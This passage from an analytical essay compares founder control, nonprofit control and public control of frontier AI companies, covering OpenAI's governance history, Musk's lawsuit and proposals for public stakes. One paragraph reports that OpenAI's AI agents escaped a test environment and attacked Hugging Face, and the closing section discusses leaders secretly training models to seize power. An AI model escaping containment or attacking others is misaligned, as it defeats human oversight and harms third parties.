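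Some theorists expect supervoting shares to make founders easier to replace. If a company has 100 shares and the founder's ten supervoting shares carry a majority of the votes, a buyer can take control by buying those ten, instead of the 51 needed if every share had one vote. The founder knows more about the company than the buyer and can use that advantage to hold out for a high price, but he gains less from doing so when he has fewer shares to sell. This mechanism is weak at Meta, where supervoting shares generally lose their extra votes when sold. It also doesn't make a founder who values power more than money any more willing to sell.

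### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

American founders can choose which state's law governs their company, even if it does most of its business elsewhere. Delaware depends heavily on revenue from incorporations, so it has a reason to please controlling shareholders. In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) calls the result a race to the bottom.

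Delaware changed its law in 2024 to let companies grant large early investors special rights over the board's decisions. In 2025, after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies, the state made it harder for shareholders to challenge transactions in which insiders have a conflict of interest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still left for Nevada and encouraged others to follow. Texas has limited shareholder lawsuits and created specialised business courts.

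Lawsuits matter because shareholders can sometimes win in court even when a founder has enough votes to defeat them. In 2016 Zuckerberg used his voting majority to approve a plan that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of Facebook's equity. Facing a shareholder suit, the company dropped the plan in September 2017. Texas now allows a company to let only holders of at least 3% of its shares sue. Under that rule, very few investors could have brought such a case.

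Some legal scholars defend the changes because they think Delaware's judges had begun to police controlling shareholders too strictly and were driving companies away. Both sides can cite Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, a software company in which Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, also had a large stake. Shareholders claimed that Oracle had paid too much, and Ellison won after more than five years of litigation. His defenders consider those years a waste, but Renta sees the case as the kind of scrutiny that the new law makes easier to escape.

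Even strict rules would not have protected the public directly. Shareholders who sue over such a deal seek to recover what the company or its investors lost, so their suit does not help people harmed by a profitable product.

### Harm to shareholders and power over the public

Researchers who use share prices to judge founder control can miss harm to the public or even count it as a success. Suppose a founder uses his company's market power to charge customers another $1 billion. Shareholders gain, and the company's Tobin's Q goes up. If he instead gives up $1 billion to delay releasing a dangerous model, Q goes down. The discount that investors get on dual-class shares does not compensate the public, because the public did not buy the shares.

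In *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), an advocacy brief for investors, Open MIC blames social media's harm to the public partly on founders' protection from their investors, and expects worse from AI. Showing that founder control caused the damage would require evidence that similar companies without it did less harm. Investors with more power over Facebook might have demanded either safer products or more advertising.

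Davis makes a political argument, quoting a 1946 document in which American occupation officials in Germany warned that political democracy cannot long survive the loss of economic democracy. But those officials were breaking up monopolies and cartels, so their warning was more about the size of companies than about who votes in them.

Founder control makes it more likely that one person will direct a company's power for decades. A founder can outlast the officials who regulate him. When he makes a threat or promise, those officials know he will probably still be there to carry it out, which they cannot assume of a hired chief executive.

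### Could a protected founder put safety first?

Defenders of founder control can also use Bebchuk and Kastiel's arithmetic, because a founder with a small stake bears only a small share of the cost of a conscientious decision, just as he does with a wasteful one. If delaying a dangerous model costs a company $1 billion, a founder with 13% of the equity loses $130 million. He will choose the delay if he cares more about safety than about that sum, and investors who object cannot replace him. The directors of a widely held company might face a campaign to remove them for the same decision.

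This is a serious reply, but it goes beyond the usual case for dual-class shares. Goshen and Hamdani defend a founder's freedom to pursue higher profits, which investors share. A founder who puts safety first may be asking investors to accept lower profits for other people's benefit.

Voting control protects founders only from shareholders. They still have to keep up with rivals and pay suppliers. Anthropic's founders, for example, cannot use their votes to cancel the company's commitments to pay for computing power. Founders may also want profit, or want to win, as much as any investor does. Because shareholders can't overrule them, they can refuse money for the sake of safety, but they can also change their minds later.

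To make his promise enforceable, the founder would first have to state it in terms an outsider can check. If he promises "adequate safeguards", he gets to judge what is adequate. It would be much harder to evade a promise not to use a model, even inside the company, until a named evaluator has tested it and reported a particular result. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models and protection from dismissal by the founder.

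The promise would also have to be somewhere the founder cannot rewrite it alone. Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause development because the pledge was part of its own policy. A clause in the charter would be firmer if changing it required the consent of an independent holder of a separate class of shares.

Someone must then be willing and able to enforce the promise before the model is in use, because damages paid years later could not undo the harm. Shareholders are poor candidates because keeping the promise may cost them money. An independent trust or a state attorney general has less of a financial conflict, but needs the expertise and the legal right to act.

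A founder could also agree to lose his special votes if he broke the promise. The economists Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao have proposed a similar rule, under which supervoting shares would gradually lose their extra votes if a company performed badly year after year. For a safety promise, the lost votes would have to go to a body with a duty to protect the public, because simply removing them would strengthen ordinary shareholders, who might want the dangerous product released sooner.

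Each of these measures takes some control away from the founder. If he can still cancel all of them, the public can rely only on his promise not to. If he gives up that power, much of the protection comes from whoever can now overrule him, and a company without a controlling founder could have that protection too.

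## Do nonprofit institutions hold power differently?

The people who make a nonprofit's decisions have no claim on its profits. That removes one reason to misuse power, but someone must still choose those people and be able to dismiss them. OpenAI is the best test among the leading AI companies, because a nonprofit has controlled it since 2015 while investors paid for most of its growth. Nonprofit hospitals and foundation-owned companies have longer track records, but under less financial pressure.

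### No profits, but no owners either

Hansmann's theory of contract failure holds that people have more reason to trust a nonprofit when they cannot judge what they are getting. The theory applies well to AI safety because outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company tested a model. If a company saves $100 million by skipping tests, a founder with 42% of the equity gains $42 million, while a nonprofit's director would gain nothing from the same saving.

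The non-distribution constraint weakens a nonprofit director's motive to cheat for profit, but it doesn't discourage waste. The director owns no equity, so he loses nothing if the organisation wastes $100 million. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's arithmetic, a controller with 5% of the equity will accept a company loss of up to 20 times his private gain, and for a controller with no equity there is no limit. That gain might be prestige, an easier job or a contract for another company he owns.

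A nonprofit has no owners who could stop its leader. Hansmann called a nonprofit "mutual" if its donors or customers elect the board and "entrepreneurial" if they do not, as when directors choose their own successors. OpenAI's nonprofit is entrepreneurial in this sense. Such a self-selecting board can keep control indefinitely, while a founder's control ends when he dies or sells his shares.

A nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to serve its purposes, but typically only another director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Almost none of these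 people can vote on OpenAI's mission or sue over it.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's original charter committed it to funding AI research that would benefit the public. OpenAI would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left the directors to decide when to open source it.

Musk was an important early donor to OpenAI, giving $38 million through an intermediary according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), or around $45 million according to Fortune (2025). In early 2018 he proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into Tesla. His donations gave him no votes, so he needed the consent of three of his co-founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They refused, and he left the board that year.

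Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI's contracts told investors that the mission came first, and its website advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation. Commercial licences excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI.

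Formally, the nonprofit had given up little control. But employees now held equity in the for-profit arm. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023 and supplied the computers. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could remove any director without warning, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

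Microsoft announced on 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. That day almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of the staff. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, and later counts reached 745 of 770. Sutskever signed, though he had voted to dismiss Altman. On 22 November Altman was back as chief executive, under a new board of D'Angelo and two newcomers.

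The directors kept their legal power and could have refused to give way, but they would then have controlled a nonprofit with hardly any staff, while its main supplier employed the people who had left. A board can dismiss an executive without much trouble unless nearly everyone else is prepared to follow that executive out.

Money was probably part of the reason for the revolt. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead in early 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But in their letter, employees mainly attacked the board's competence, and the directors had given them little explanation. Toner later said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The board might have won if it had prepared the staff and had a respected successor ready.

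Altman also had to make concessions. He gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation by outside lawyers, and he rejoined the board after they concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If he had held the voting control that Zuckerberg has at Meta, he could have replaced the directors without support from the staff, Microsoft or anyone else. The nonprofit board checked Altman much less than its legal powers suggested, but more than Meta's board checks Zuckerberg.

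### Did OpenAI suffer "amoral drift"?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments. Suppose a company refuses to pollute and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 shares can gain $10,000 by selling. She might be willing to give that up to prevent the pollution, but with hundreds of millions of shares outstanding, her refusal would almost certainly change nothing. So she sells, and so do others who feel as she does. Directors who see this coming may start polluting first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Some directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

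Hart and Zingales suggest several ways for a founder to keep dispersed shareholders from giving up the company's mission for profit, including charter provisions against harmful activity, shares with unequal votes, and an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. Founder control and nonprofit control are thus two remedies for the same problem, and both depend on the people in control continuing to believe in the mission.

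OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders and no bidder could buy it, so drift could not have started there in the way Hart and Zingales describe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes a different cause, pressure from "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers that own a large claim on future profits and that the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but OpenAI's researchers could take their skills to a competitor, and Microsoft could hire them. The chapter presents this account of November 2023 as partly speculative.

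It suggests paying employees a number of shares that depends on safety results, or borrowing from lenders who forgive the debt if the company keeps to its mission. Either would make abandoning the mission expensive for the people who could otherwise push for it. But the first requires someone to measure safety, and few lenders would accept the terms of the second.

Later events look like drift. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman were gone, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The motive is harder to establish. At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyers said that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). People who believed that a safety-minded laboratory had to stay at the frontier might have made the same choices without wanting to get rich. Whatever the motive, the need for capital pushed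 the nonprofit towards giving up control.

### What the attorneys general won in 2025

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the business would have become a public benefit corporation that ran itself, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the conversion in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, after pressure from both, and completed the restructuring that October. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the conversion, compares the old structure with the plan and the outcome.

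| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole enterprise | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best a balance | Mission only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold; no profit caps |
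| Decisions about AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved, apart from safety and security decisions |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests when they decide what to charge for ChatGPT, but may consider only the mission when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell itself.

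The OpenAI Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to object but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop OpenAI from going ahead.

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but pointed out several weaknesses. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. Removal would be difficult if the Foundation voted its 22.5% stake against it, because about 86% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour.

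The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing one. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so the overlap is almost as large as it was at the restructuring.

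The review also alleges self-dealing. It says that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that he, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These holdings do not show that OpenAI paid too much. But the non-distribution constraint gives little protection here, since it does not stop a nonprofit's subsidiary from buying from companies that insiders partly own, so the protection has to come from directors with no stake in the deal.

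The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI could affect its judgement. It receives extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. Directors are not allowed to keep the proceeds, but those who want to use the money to cure diseases may still be reluctant to slow the company down.

### Who can enforce the mission?

Musk sued as a donor in 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for the stated purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that no such trust existed and that Musk had no right to enforce one. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let the case go to trial. Musk wanted her to remove Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award damages that news reports put at $134 billion or $150 billion.

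After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

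Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually, because a donor may have little evidence at the time of the first commercial deal and may miss the deadline by waiting for a clear pattern. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier.

That leaves the attorneys general, who have other interests to consider. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

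Bonta nevertheless sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asked the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

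The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which the state could also use against Meta or SpaceX. OpenAI's nonprofit status mattered more in 2025, when it let two attorneys general negotiate over who would control the company. No official had a similar opportunity when Zuckerberg arranged his voting control of Meta.

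### Hospitals and nursing homes

More than half of American community hospitals are nonprofits, and they do much the same work as for-profit ones, so economists can compare how the two use market power. In 1996 a federal judge allowed two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, to merge, partly because he trusted their boards of local businesspeople not to exploit patients. The economist William Lynk had found that nonprofit hospitals in California charged less in more concentrated markets.

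Later research contradicted him. Emmett Keeler, Glenn Melnick and Jack Zwanziger studied Californian hospitals from 1986 to 1994. They found that nonprofits, like for-profit hospitals, charged more where they had less competition, and that the effect on nonprofits' prices grew over the period.

High prices might be defensible if nonprofits spent the extra money on the poor. Cory Capps, Dennis Carlton and Guy David tested this in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (2020), again with data from California. They found no evidence that nonprofit hospitals that gained market power provided more free care, or more of the services that lose money, than for-profit hospitals in the same position.

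Mark Duggan studied what happened after California began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Both nonprofit and for-profit private hospitals sought the patients who had become profitable. He concluded that managers of private nonprofits responded to financial incentives just as strongly as managers of for-profit hospitals.

Nonprofit nursing homes tend to do better than for-profit ones in research on quality of care, which residents often cannot judge or report. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in 2009. In 40 of them, all statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes, while in only three did they all favour for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results. The studies compared existing homes, which may differ in ways besides ownership, but the pattern is what Hansmann's theory predicts.

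Nonprofit control of an AI company would therefore probably do little to hold down prices. It might do more to improve safety testing that outsiders cannot check. But the evidence from nursing homes may not fully apply, because a nursing home can cover its expenses with fees, while a frontier AI company has to keep raising money from investors.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's shares but about 77% of its votes, because it owns shares that carry ten votes each, as Zuckerberg does. Unlike Zuckerberg, the foundation has no heirs and must spend its income on the purposes in its charter.

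Steen Thomsen and three co-authors found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. In an earlier study of listed Danish companies, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned ones performed no worse financially than the rest. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already strong, which would explain part of these results. The managers' longer tenure is a concern for anyone worried about entrenched power.

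Foundations can nevertheless act forcefully. In May 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. That October, its chair and six other directors said they would also leave because they disagreed with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how much to change the board. The foundation's chair became the company's chair. The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's nonprofit had failed, but its task was easier. It was responding to poor commercial results, so investors had less reason to resist, and no rival was offering to hire the whole staff.

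Evidence from the United States is scarce because few foundations there have controlled large companies since the 1970s. A 1969 tax law generally bars private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews European research suggesting that a foundation protects its mission better when its directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI's overlapping boards fall well short of that separation.

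### What can a nonprofit AI developer afford?

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has stayed closer to OpenAI's original plan than OpenAI has. Most developers of open-weight models publish little more than the trained parameters. For its Olmo models, the institute also releases the training data, the code and versions saved during training, so other researchers can trace what a model learned and when, or repeat the training with changes. By publishing this much, the institute gives up most of the power that comes from controlling a model, because it cannot keep a better version of the training method to itself.

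Its models are small, however. The largest Olmo model of 2025 had 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, which Moonshot released that year, had about a trillion. In August 2025 the institute announced $152 million in support for a five-year project to build open models for science, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, and $77 million from Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so $152 million would have covered less than three days of that spending.

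Even the richest charities could not pay for frontier AI for long. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, had an endowment of about $77 billion at the end of 2024. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion, and at that rate the entire endowment would last about a year and a half.

A nonprofit could keep up for longer if its own AI business funded it, as Novo Nordisk's profits fund its foundation's grants. But it would first have to build that business, and OpenAI needed outside investors to build its own. A nonprofit that refuses outside investment can still do valuable research on models a generation or more behind, but it would need government funding to train the most capable ones.

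## Do public institutions hold power differently?

A government can raise enough money to build frontier AI, which no charity can. It also answers to people a founder can ignore. Voters can replace its leaders, legislators can refuse it money, and courts can order it to stop. But a government already runs the army and the police and writes the laws, and control of AI would add to those powers.

### What public control adds

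A founder with most of the shareholder votes can stay in control for life, while an elected president or prime minister has to face the voters again within a few years. But elections give voters little control over a public AI laboratory, because they are also voting on taxes, prices and wars, and few would switch parties over one agency. Control of the laboratory also passes to whoever wins, so people who would trust today's government with it have to trust the next one too.

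Budgets are a more precise check. A public laboratory usually needs new money from the legislature each year, so legislators can close it by not approving any. Meta doesn't need a yearly vote to keep spending its advertising revenue.

Courts can hold a government to a constitution that mostly does not bind companies. In the United States, the First Amendment stops a federal agency from punishing people for their opinions, but it does not stop a company from refusing them as customers. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but not from a company, although the agency can withhold classified documents and trade secrets.

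Public ownership also changes workers' incentives. In 1997 the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared a government that hires a contractor with one that does the work itself. A contractor who keeps whatever he saves has a strong reason to cut costs, even in ways that lower quality without breaching the contract. A public employee gains little from such a cut, but also little from a good new idea. Public provision therefore suits tasks where hidden cuts do great harm and innovation matters less. Safety testing fits that description better than AI development does, so the argument supports public testing more clearly than public AI laboratories.

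All these checks depend on someone outside the government's inner circle knowing what it is doing, and on some officials being able to say no to others. Suppose a founder wants to use his company's AI to find and punish his critics. He can search what they have published and close their accounts, but he cannot read their tax returns or arrest them, and the police might investigate him. A government that owned the same AI could also use it to search their tax and phone records, then send officers to arrest them. The officials who would normally investigate might work for the person who ordered it.

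### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had almost no outside checks. President Franklin Roosevelt approved it, and the army ran it from 1942. Private companies such as DuPont built and operated many of the plants. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The War Department hid the spending in larger budget items, and few members of Congress knew what the money was for before the bombs were dropped.

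Senator Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in military contracts. When its staff came across the Manhattan Project in 1943, the secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he did. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945. That July, about 70 of its scientists signed a petition asking him not to use the atomic bomb unless detailed surrender terms had been published and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

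Secrecy made sense during a war in which Germany might have been building a bomb too, but much of it outlasted the war. In 1946 Congress transferred control of nuclear technology from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a joint committee of Congress had a legal right to know what they were doing. The commission had a near-total monopoly on the material for bombs and the plants that made it. Information about the design of nuclear weapons was secret as soon as it existed, even if someone outside the government came up with it.

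Insiders at the US Atomic Energy Commission could now object, but with little effect. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission refused to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

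People outside the government had even less protection. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. A 1947 commission memorandum advised against releasing documents about experiments on people if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

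Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, 28 years after creating it, and gave the regulation of nuclear power to a separate agency. Critics had complained for years that the commission promoted the industry it was supposed to police. Congress did not need the commission's consent, whereas Meta's other shareholders cannot reorganise the company unless Zuckerberg agrees. The government's nuclear monopoly also achieved one of its main purposes, which was to keep private companies from owning and selling nuclear weapons.

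### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Richer members pay more towards its budget, but each member has one vote on its governing council. The council can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds majority of all members, which took 17 votes when CERN had 25 members in 2025. A member can also leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

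CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Researchers from many non-member countries take part in its experiments, although the council ended cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine. One of CERN's staff invented the World Wide Web, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software without a licence.

Governments could share control of CERN because none of them expected to gain much by keeping its discoveries to itself. Its experiments don't produce weapons or a service that millions of people would pay for, whereas AI can produce both. CERN also didn't need to move quickly. Its council approved its largest particle collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. A public AI laboratory that moved at that speed would fall far behind private companies.

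The Human Genome Project is another precedent for sharing the results of public research. Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, prefers it to nuclear weapons as a model for AI. The project's laboratories put new DNA sequences online within about a day, which limited how much Celera, a private competitor, could keep for its own customers. The project did not need a monopoly to do this, but it needed enough public money to keep up with Celera.

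### What public AI exists now?

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the most open models that a public institution has built. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the parameters, the training code and the means of reconstructing the training data, so outsiders can check what went into the model. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, about twice as many as the Allen Institute's largest Olmo model of that year but far fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K2.

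The Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation. JUPITER, a European machine that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s that December, more than 70 times JUPITER's total.

Governments plan to build larger machines. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. New chips are much faster than an H100, so five such sites might come close to the computing power OpenAI used in December 2025, but OpenAI is expanding too. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced that it would build a 100,000-chip system at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle. Governments that build their largest machines with private partners still depend partly on companies whose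 power they might want to limit.

American researchers outside the large companies can also apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Technology companies donate some of the computing power and models. A federal task force had proposed a full programme costing $2.6 billion over six years.

A government can also limit private power by testing companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Its American counterpart gets only $10 million a year. The British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model while access was still restricted. But Britain has no frontier AI law requiring companies to submit their models, so the institute depends on their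 cooperation.

Some critics want governments to have that legal power before letting companies raise more money. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published before Anthropic's listing, called for licences and independent testing before a model's release, because nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Such a law would let a public agency veto a founder's decisions without giving the agency its own model to misuse.

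### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

If AI companies gave the American government 5% of their shares, as Altman has suggested, the government would gain money but not necessarily any control. Steven Hill and John Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value such stakes in six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at about $800 billion. Trump told *Time* magazine that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His government bought about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in 2025 but got no seat on its board.

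Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to gain both money and control from AI companies. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on them, paid in shares. A commission would use the votes attached to those shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

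Even owning half of a founder-controlled company might not give the government control of it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique of the bill, points out that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. Suppose Meta had 100 shares and Zuckerberg owned 13, each with ten votes rather than one. He would have 130 of 217 votes, or 60%. If Meta gave the government 100 new shares with one vote each, he would have 130 of 317, or 41%, and the government would have 32%. Zuckerberg would lose his majority but still have more votes than anyone else. Anthropic's founders would keep 50.1% of the general vote unless the law overrode the company's charter. So the promised board seats would matter more than the shares.

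The president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would have to approve them, Newsday reports. They could restrain founders, but they would restrain the president only if he could not dismiss them for disagreeing with him. Trump dismissed Democratic members of several independent American agencies in 2025. If a president controlled all seven commissioners, he would have a large block of votes in every major AI company.

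A government with shares in AI companies also loses money when it regulates them strictly. If its stake were worth $800 billion, it would lose $8 billion for every 1% fall in the companies' value. Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay more than $1,000 a year to every American, so voters too would have a direct interest in the companies' profits. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

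Public ownership could also weaken competition. Like any investor with shares in several rivals, the government might lose money when those companies cut prices to compete. It would have to choose between cheaper AI for customers and larger dividends for everyone.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies themselves might welcome a government stake as protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has similarly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting government involvement to escape legal liability, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

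Others defend or reject public ownership on principle. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), pointing out that people have called for central control of every major new technology. That is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it doesn't settle the matter, since few people regret that governments took sole charge of nuclear weapons.

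### One national project or several?

The American government could go further and merge the leading companies into a single national project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a group that researches the consequences of advanced AI, compares this with keeping several projects. The essay tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because merging would concentrate power.

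Merging the companies would give them less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead of one another. The gain might be modest, because the government could also regulate separate companies, and competitors have some reason to expose one another's unsafe systems. By pooling its chips, the United States might get far enough ahead of China to slow down later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and American leaders who had promised to beat China would find it hard to pause.

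A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more attractive target. It might also employ more people, which would give attackers more ways in. One author of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* gave an example in the comments on the online version, in which the government replaces three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

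A critic in the same comments gave an example, with invented figures, that favours a single project. In it, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three companies, the thief has to divide the effort, and the chance of success against each falls to 33%. If the companies' defences fail independently, the chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. A co-author of the essay replied that several companies need only be secure enough, and that the government could probably protect two to five of them to a high standard.

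The strongest objection to a single project is that a merger would remove several of the obstacles its leaders would face if they tried to seize power with AI. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to notice if its leaders secretly trained a model to favour their own interests. With no competitors, they could also keep the best models for themselves. The president could pay much closer attention to one project than to five. The government could design the project with limits, for example by letting private companies adapt and sell its models, but leaders could abolish those limits more easily than they could recreate competitors.

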